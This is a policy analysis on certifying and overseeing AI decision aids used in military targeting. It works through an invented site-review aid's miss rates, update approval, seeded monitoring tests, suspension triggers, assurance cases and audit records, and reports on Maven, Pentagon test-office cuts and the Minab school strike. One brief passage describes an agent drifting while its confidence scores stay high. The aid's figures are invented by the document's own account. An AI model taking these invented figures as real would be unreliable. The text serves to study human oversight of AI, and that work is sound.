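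Reports of mistaken strikes should lead to an immediate investigation, but a lack of reports shouldn't count as evidence that the decision aid still meets its limits.

### Approving updates

Certifying each new version of the aid from scratch would be the safest course, and it makes sense for a new role or a different kind of model. But if the developers release a retrained version every month, full recertification would probably exhaust the supply of test sites. The test that allows one miss in 93 changed sites would require 1,116 fresh sites a year. A good aid that misses only 1% of changed sites would also fail about three of the 12 tests by chance.

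Testers could instead concentrate on what changed, but they might then miss damage to something the update wasn't meant to affect. Training the aid to recognise clinics, for instance, could make it worse at recognising schools. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour after an update to the AI. It also requires fresh evidence of satisfactory performance after a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system.

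*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes replaying an agent's real past cases with a new model in place of the old one. The software checks whether the two models' observations, inferences and verdicts match. Replaying 50 cases gives an overall agreement rate, but if the new model queries a source that the old one never consulted, the record contains no response to return.

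Agreement with the old version is a weak measure of an updated system's quality, because changed sites are too rare to affect the agreement rate much. Testers should examine each disagreement, and they still need cases with known answers to find errors that both versions make.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a third approach. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can have certain future changes approved together with the original device, then make them without applying again. The manufacturer's plan describes the changes, sets out how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

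Under the December 2024 guidance, FDA treats it as a deviation if the manufacturer doesn't or can't follow the plan, for example because a retrained model fails its performance criteria. Selling a device after a deviation can lead to seizure or a court order. The labelling should warn users that updates may change how the device performs. For many devices, a competitor that seeks approval by comparison must compare its product with the version that preceded the planned changes, which stops a series of small declines from lowering the standard.

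A plan for the site-review aid might allow monthly retraining on images from the two named suppliers. Each retrained version would have to miss no more than one of 93 fresh changed sites, and do no worse than the originally certified version on schools, clinics and housing. A new supplier, region or role would fall outside the plan. The envelope's expiry entry would need amending, because any change to the model currently ends the certificate.

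The plan should cover the analysts too. An update that reduces total errors may still introduce a new kind, and the analysts' qualification test covers only the old kinds. An analyst hundreds of miles from a site has less chance of spotting an unfamiliar mistake than a doctor, who can often compare a device's result with the patient in front of them.

The reasoning in the European Union's AI Act is similar, though the Act doesn't apply to purely military systems. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a "substantial modification" is a change that wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The paper describes unplanned drift as the hardest case, because nobody decided to make the change.

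### Continuous approval

The Pentagon already has a procedure, called continuous authorisation to operate, for software that changes constantly. It replaces periodic security approvals with constant monitoring. In its implementation guide, the Pentagon notes that many parts of the department find the ordinary approval the longest step in developing and deploying software. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Officials Launch New Way to Constantly Monitor Risks* reports that the US Army has begun applying the idea to existing software.

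There are strong reasons to approve updates quickly, and safety is one of them. If an update would cut the aid's miss rate from 5% to 2%, a 90-day wait for approval means about 22 additional misses. Security fixes can be even more urgent. Approval that takes months also encourages staff to build their own unapproved tools.

But a bad update can do similar damage. If it raises the miss rate to 15% and the alarm takes 20 days to sound, the aid will miss 16 more sites than it would have without the update. The British directive warns that rapid release cycles can cause problems for dependable systems, because developers start writing the next version before tests of the last one have finished.

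Continuous authorisation, like the ordinary security approval, concerns cyber risk, not the quality of the system's advice. Under the department's memo (DoD, 2022), a system's owners must understand and monitor all activity within its security boundary, respond to attacks in real time and use an approved method of software development. The authorising official and a senior security officer then present the case for authorisation to the department's chief information security officer.

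Critics could reasonably worry that this process leaves no separate decision to field a system. According to the department's definition, quoted by AFCEA, traditional risk assessments and authorisations "become redundant" in a mature organisation. If each release goes out automatically because the monitors show nothing wrong, nobody has to ask whether commanders should still use the system for its current purpose. A platform could move from sharing information to nominating targets through a series of releases, each too small to prompt that question.

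Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence about agents can come only from service, which makes the decision to field them "a continuing act". This can still include separate decisions, with automatic monitoring approving routine releases within a change plan and a named person signing for each new role and each renewal. That person should see error rates for the advice, because security monitoring won't supply them.

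### Expiry and suspension

The invented aid's certificate expires on 30 June 2027, and anyone who wants to keep using the aid after that has to show that it still works. Without an expiry date, use would continue until someone proved that the aid had become unreliable, which is difficult when errors stay hidden. For renewal, they might present the latest seeded tests, a new sample of randomly chosen sites checked without imagery, and the results of a recent exercise with the current analysts. If the certificate expires during a campaign, the certifying authority could grant a 30-day extension based on the seeded tests alone.

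The aid should be restricted or stopped before then if certain events occur. Richard and colleagues consider the right thresholds for agents an unresolved question, but a headquarters can calculate reasonable ones for a simple classifier, as in these invented rules.

| Trigger | First response | Condition for normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten misses in 100 seeded tests | An analyst checks each "confirmed" site before it goes on a strike list | Fewer than ten misses in a second batch of 100 |
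| Five misses in a block of 25 seeded tests | Suspend the aid | The developers find the cause, and the aid passes a new test |
| The live aid and frozen copy mark an image differently | Return to the certified version | The developers explain the difference |
| A strike hits a civilian site that the aid had marked "confirmed" | Suspend the aid and recheck all current marks | The certifying authority signs |
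| Signs that an enemy has altered the images | Suspend the aid | The owner investigates and signs |

The second batch in the first row makes false alarms less disruptive. The control team can run 100 stored images in minutes if it keeps a reserve of unused ones. An aid that misses 5%, its limit, would fail both batches less than 0.1% of the time, while one that misses 15% would fail both about 89% of the time.

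### Who may stop a system in wartime

A commander who urgently needs targets has a strong motive to treat an alarm as false. The rules should therefore make it easier to stop the aid than to restart it. Any shift leader could suspend it immediately, but only its owner or the certifying authority could restore normal use. A commander who used a suspended aid in an emergency should have to sign for doing so, as for any other override.

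It isn't publicly clear who could suspend Maven during a campaign, or how its users would work without it. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military had used for analysing data. Units may therefore have no older systems to return to if Maven is suspended.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how slow a withdrawal can be. Six days after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Feinberg ordered wider adoption of Maven, which was using Claude, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report carried by The News International. On 11 September, more than six months after the designation, Vincent (2026) was still describing a fast-tracked migration in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

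The dispute concerned the supplier's reliability, not a measured rise in wrong advice, so officials may have seen no need to stop at once. A headquarters whose aid had started to miss three times as many schools as before couldn't wait that long, so it would need to have a tested replacement or a practised manual procedure ready in advance.

### Working without the aid

If the hypothetical aid stops, three analysts can check 72 sites a day, so they would need about five and a half days to check the full list of 400. If unchecked sites are kept off the strike list, commanders would have at most 72 sites a day to choose from.

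Suspending the aid does not automatically make each strike safer. Analysts working alone miss 20% of changed sites, while the faulty aid misses 15%. Among 72 sites from the original list, analysts alone would miss an average of 0.29 changed sites. If they instead checked 72 sites that the faulty aid had already marked "confirmed", they would miss an average of about 0.05, assuming their errors are independent of the aid's. The real figure would probably be higher.

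If misses rise moderately, adding a human check is therefore better than switching the aid off. This reasoning fails if an enemy has tampered with the images, because the enemy could then choose which sites the aid gets wrong. The tampering might also deceive analysts looking at the same images.

Staff also need to practise working manually. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it essential to train users on difficult cases that force them back to earlier ways of working. An analyst who has spent a year resolving flags may never have searched an unmarked list. The headquarters could rehearse manual searches one day a month, using seeded sites to check whether the 20% miss rate still holds.

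Stopping the aid doesn't correct the marks it has already produced. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a disaster-response scenario in which an agent that assesses drone images begins to drift while its confidence scores stay high. The software sends new work to a backup agent, and people review the reports from the affected period. For the site-review aid, that would mean rechecking about 353 sites currently marked "confirmed", which would take three analysts almost five days.

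Some of those marks will have spread to other systems. A planner may have copied one into a briefing, or an agent may have stored it and drawn further conclusions from it. Richard and colleagues warn that damage can build up before a correction reaches every copy. The headquarters therefore needs a record of who received each mark, and should hold any strike that depends on one until an analyst has rechecked the site.

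## What independent overseers can check

The seeded tests, exercise results and override records for the hypothetical site-review aid come from people who run it and may want to keep it. A legislator, an ally or an investigator can't repeat most of that work and often can't see it. They need someone independent to check whether the evidence supports the certificate and to tell them as much as secrecy rules allow.

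### Building an assurance case and attacking it

Kapusta and colleagues build an assurance case from a single top claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk. Developers divide that claim into sub-claims narrow enough to support with evidence, then explain why the evidence supports each one. Reviewers look for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate any of these steps.

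The case below and all the aid's figures are invented. Suppose the top claim for the aid is that it and its analysts leave at most 0.8 changed sites a day on the list, half as many as analysts do when working alone.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid misses at most 5% of changed sites | It flagged all 59 changed sites in a test | An aid over the limit would rarely do this | The test sites were easier than real ones |
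| Analysts accept at least 95% of correct flags | An exercise with planted cases | The exercise used the same staff, screen and tempo | Analysts took more care because they knew it was an exercise |
| The aid never uses an image over 30 days old | The gate blocked every old image in a trial | The gate's code is simple and hasn't changed | A supplier put the wrong date on an image |
| Staff would notice within 20 days if the miss rate tripled | A schedule of 100 seeded tests every 20 days | The alarm would sound 94% of the time | Developers trained the new version on the seeds |

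If the first two sub-claims hold, the aid misses 0.4 sites a day and analysts wrongly dismiss another 0.38, so the total stays just under 0.8.

A reviewer can challenge a sub-claim directly, for example by finding a year-old image that got past the gate. The evidence may also be wrong, perhaps because testers recorded the wrong answer for six sites. The hardest problems to spot are those where the evidence is accurate but doesn't support the sub-claim, for example because the test sites were too easy.

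Suppose a reviewer finds that only three of the 59 test sites were hard to recognise from above, while checks on the ground suggest that a fifth of all changed sites are that hard. An aid that missed 63% of hard sites would still flag all three about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a miss rate that high. At that rate, the aid would miss about 13% of all changed sites even if it never missed an easy one. Together with the dismissed flags, this would leave about 1.4 changed sites a day on the list, and the top claim would fail.

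The reviewer has shown only that the test doesn't rule out the aid being this bad. The developers could test 59 hard sites, or narrow the claim to changes that are easy to see and have people check the rest. They shouldn't repeat the original test with more easy sites, even though that would produce a more impressive number.

An assurance case can also be complete but worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the document as paperwork. A reviewer should therefore ask which doubts the developers looked for and what they changed as a result, because developers who changed nothing probably didn't look very hard.

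### The 2025 assurance framework

The framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose for American defence systems has three phases. In the first, developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, define the claims, and decide what evidence each claim requires and who will review it. Deciding this before testing makes it harder to lower the standard once the results are in.

In the second phase, developers plan an assessment, run it, analyse the results, fix what they can and check that the fixes worked. They then submit the case for review and acceptance, and repeat these steps until the relevant stakeholders accept the top claim. The third phase covers monitoring, changes and incidents once the system is in service.

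Its main advantage for an overseer is that it combines safety, security, legal and performance evidence in one argument, which helps to close gaps between separate test teams.

The framework sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't specify who must do the reviewing, so a programme could follow every step with reviewers from its own staff. Kapusta and colleagues hope the documents will give confidence to people "subjected to the system". For the aid, those people would include a family living beside a listed site, but they have no defined role in accepting the case. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework on a real programme and acknowledge that practical use needs more detail.

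### The powers of each overseer

Powers vary between countries, and these are typical ones.

| Overseer | Can see | Can compel | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent military testers | Test plans, raw results and the system itself | Adequate tests, for programmes under their oversight | Reports to ministers and legislators, often with a public version |
| Inspectors general | Most internal records, including secret ones | Documents, but not agreement to a recommendation | Redacted reports |
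| National auditors | Records on spending and performance | Access, but not change | Public reports, with secret versions for legislators |
| Legislatures | What officials and witnesses disclose | Testimony, reports and conditions on money, if a majority agrees | Almost anything that isn't secret |
| Courts | Evidence in cases they agree to hear | Disclosure, subject to secrecy rules | Judgments |
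| Allies | What agreements and contracts allow | Nothing, but they can refuse to use the system | Their own findings, within secrecy agreements |
| UN investigators | Witnesses, imagery and weapon fragments they can reach | Nothing | Their full findings |

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 after failures such as the Sergeant York air defence gun and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO. The armed services run most of the tests. The office judges whether those tests are adequate and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

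In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, citing a review that found redundancies. Former officials thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without making equipment less safe, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, told USNI News that 30 people could not do everything the law requires of the office.

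A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects of the cuts. The testing office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and later removed 90 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). POGO counts 99 removals. Some of these programmes had been cancelled or merged, so the number overstates the loss of scrutiny, but the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. Removing 90 leaves 83 programmes for 45 people, or about 1.8 each, the same as before the cuts. That average does not reflect the gaps in expertise that appeared in fields such as electronic warfare. Staff who assess individual programmes also told GAO that they had been given more of them.

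The gap is widest for equipment that the Pentagon buys quickly. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office would be even less likely to learn of an application that a command builds in two weeks.

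GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. It also raises the question of where test data should be kept, because the office relies on a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and has too little secure workspace for classified programmes. The institute doesn't sell weapons, so this is less of a problem than a supplier holding the test results for its own product. But any overseer that keeps its evidence with a contractor could lose access to it when the contract ends.

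### The inspector general's findings

The Pentagon's inspector general examined a programme that could have revealed targeting errors. The department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the Department of War OIG (2026). Officials then proposed drastic cuts. Secretary Hegseth announced no decision on them, but staff left, the steering committee stopped meeting and the Army stopped paying for a database, and by the deadline the department had fully met none of the objectives.

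The database was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025 and would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. Someone certifying a targeting aid could have compared those reports with what the aid had marked. On the day the inspector general published the findings, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026).

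*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. If such a tool helps decide which reports of harm are credible, its errors could hide those of targeting software, so it would need a behavioural envelope too.

The report also shows the limits of an inspector general's power. The inspectors could not verify the progress that headquarters had recorded in a tracking tool, because they had no access to it. Policy officials told them that the data was unreliable anyway. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the entries, and disputed several conclusions without supplying new evidence. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure that it complied with the law. The inspector general could only mark the recommendations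 "unresolved" and ask again.

A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down the damage. Publishing it still had some effect. At a House hearing, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, used it to tell Army leaders, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that by August the criticism might be leading to the programme's partial restoration.

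### What legislators can ask and demand

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 about the Minab strike. They asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified "the accuracy of this target", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). A letter from members can't compel an answer, and officials could have answered this question without showing how carefully anyone checked the target. Later reports suggest that an officer did approve it, so "yes" might have been literally true. Officials would find it harder to give a perfunctory answer if asked which images the reviewer opened, what date they carried and what warnings the screen displayed.

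Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which hosted the hearing, is a House body that can call attention to a problem but cannot advance a bill.

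Congress as a whole could require the Pentagon to report on its decision aids, as the law already requires it to report civilian deaths each year. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths for 2025, but the count left out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A law on decision aids would therefore need to define which systems and errors count, or the Pentagon could choose a definition that kept the total low.

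Members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill in July on human oversight of AI weapons. The annual defence bill is the most likely route for such limits, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A statute would last longer than a directive, which the executive can waive or revise without a vote in Congress, as a critic told Small Wars Journal (2026). But a rule that a machine may never decide to kill by itself would do little about software if people quickly approve everything it recommends.

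Parliaments elsewhere face the same shortage of information. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the British government to give Parliament enough information to scrutinise its policy. The committee accepted that some details are sensitive, but warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

### Courts, allies and UN investigators

Courts can compel disclosure, but many avoid judging military targets. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, treating the choice of target as a political question. A Dutch court did review a targeting decision in 2022. It held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan because the state had not adequately explained why its forces had considered it a military target. Under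 that approach, a state with poor records may lose even if its forces' decision was sound.

Criminal courts also need evidence of what people knew or intended. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) notes that a failure to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, though a gross failure to verify a target can help prove intent or recklessness. A log showing that an officer dismissed a warning about old data would be important evidence, as would a log showing that the warning never appeared, which might clear the officer.

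Allies can make their use of a system conditional on being allowed to inspect and test it. A British headquarters that was offered the decision aid could ask for its assurance case and then run its own test on 59 changed sites from its own region. If the supplier or the American government refused, the headquarters could decline the aid. Setting such a condition is less useful in a joint operation, where an ally may receive a finished target list without the right to see the intelligence behind it.

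UN investigators can publish without the attacker's consent. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached its findings on Minab while the Pentagon's report was still unpublished, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, identified the Tomahawk from video and satellite images, but outsiders can't learn from such sources what staff saw on their screens.

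### Secrecy, contracts and incomplete logs

Some information has to stay secret, because an enemy who knew which disguises fool the decision aid would use them. But secrecy also hides whether anyone has fixed a known problem. The Department of War OIG's public entry for one evaluation of a classified programme lists 14 open recommendations but replaces their content with "Report is Classified", so a reader can't tell whether they concern a missing signature or a dangerous fault.

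Contracts can let the supplier and the government each hold the other responsible. An auditor who examined only Palantir or only the government might miss that the company and some of Maven's users had different ideas of who checked for old intelligence. The auditor would have to compare the contract with what users believed. Independence is also harder when the supplier's employees take part in the operation. Palantir employees, including several former senior officers, keep the software running inside secure military sites, and some work at Centcom's headquarters. Logs should therefore go to a store that neither the supplier nor the unit can edit.

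The Asser Institute warns that AI can make an already difficult investigation much harder if nobody can trace how the software reached its output. The institute says platforms like Maven have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. An auditor with a record of Maven's settings on 28 February could probably tell quickly whether any of these functions were switched on. If nobody saved the settings, the auditor may not be able to find out.

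### Records for an audit

For the aid, an auditor would need at least the following records.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and standing instructions at the time of each mark | Was this the certified system? |
| The image used, with its supplier, date and signature | What evidence did the aid have? |
| The mark, the reason and every warning on the screen | What did the analyst see? |
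| Images opened, time spent and the decision | Did anyone really review it? |
| Blocks and overrides, with names and reasons | Who accepted an exception? |
| Everyone who received the mark | How far could an error spread? |
| All test results, including those of failed versions | How many attempts did it take to pass? |
| Contract terms and the list of checks not performed | Who was responsible for the data? |

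An agent would also need a log of its whole trajectory, including its memory at the start and the content that each source returned.

The auditor can test the records with the same arithmetic that testers use for the aid. If the auditor picks 59 marks at random and can reconstruct all of them, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of marks can't be reconstructed. The auditor should draw the sample from strike lists, because a sample of log entries would miss any mark that was never logged.

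The Asser Institute mentions blockchain-based audit trails as one way to make tampering visible. A simpler method is to send a copy of each day's log to an independent office that evening. Either method would reveal later changes to the log, but not entries that were false from the start.

A public summary could give the system's role, the certifying authority, the certificate's expiry date, the number of independent tests, whether the system met its limits, and the number of overrides. These details would rarely help an enemy. An auditor with security clearance should also state publicly whether the summary matches the full, secret record.

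### Speed and the commander's responsibility

The objection to outside certification is that it slows development in a contest where speed matters. Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Stanley credits Maven's progress partly to engineers who work beside its users and change the tools as they learn. A reviewer who insisted on a finished product would interrupt that process, and the delay could lead to deaths if the software is better than the procedure it replaces.

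Using the aid's invented figures, suppose an outside review takes 30 days, during which analysts work alone. If the aid is as good as its certificate requires and analysts accept every correct flag, the delay leaves 1.2 more changed sites on the list each day, or 36 in total. If the aid instead misses 40% of changed sites, fielding it adds 1.6 a day compared with analysts alone, or 288 over six months if the problem goes undetected. A review that always caught such an aid would be worth the delay if more than about one aid in nine were this bad.

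With seeded tests in service, however, the alarm would probably sound after five days and eight extra misses. The same 30-day delay would then be worthwhile only if more than four in five aids were that bad. Independent reviewers could therefore check the monitoring and the gates first, allow limited use once these work, and examine the rest of the case while the aid is in service. This approach depends on the seeds resembling real sites.

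Outside review need not add much delay if it replaces duplicated work. Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate offices now make developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report. They expect clear requirements and a shared body of evidence to speed up fielding, though nobody has yet measured how much time this would save.

A commander sees only one list and one staff, too little to notice the aid's rare errors. Reviewers can answer for whether the evidence supports the claim, while the commander answers for relying on it in a particular attack. This division addresses the other objection, that a second authority would blur responsibility because commanders already answer for every attack.

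Reviewers are biased toward delay because they get blamed for approving a bad system but seldom for delaying a good one. A deadline would help. If they have reached no finding by then, or have found against the system, the authority in charge could still field it, but would have to sign the decision and send a copy to the legislature's defence committee.
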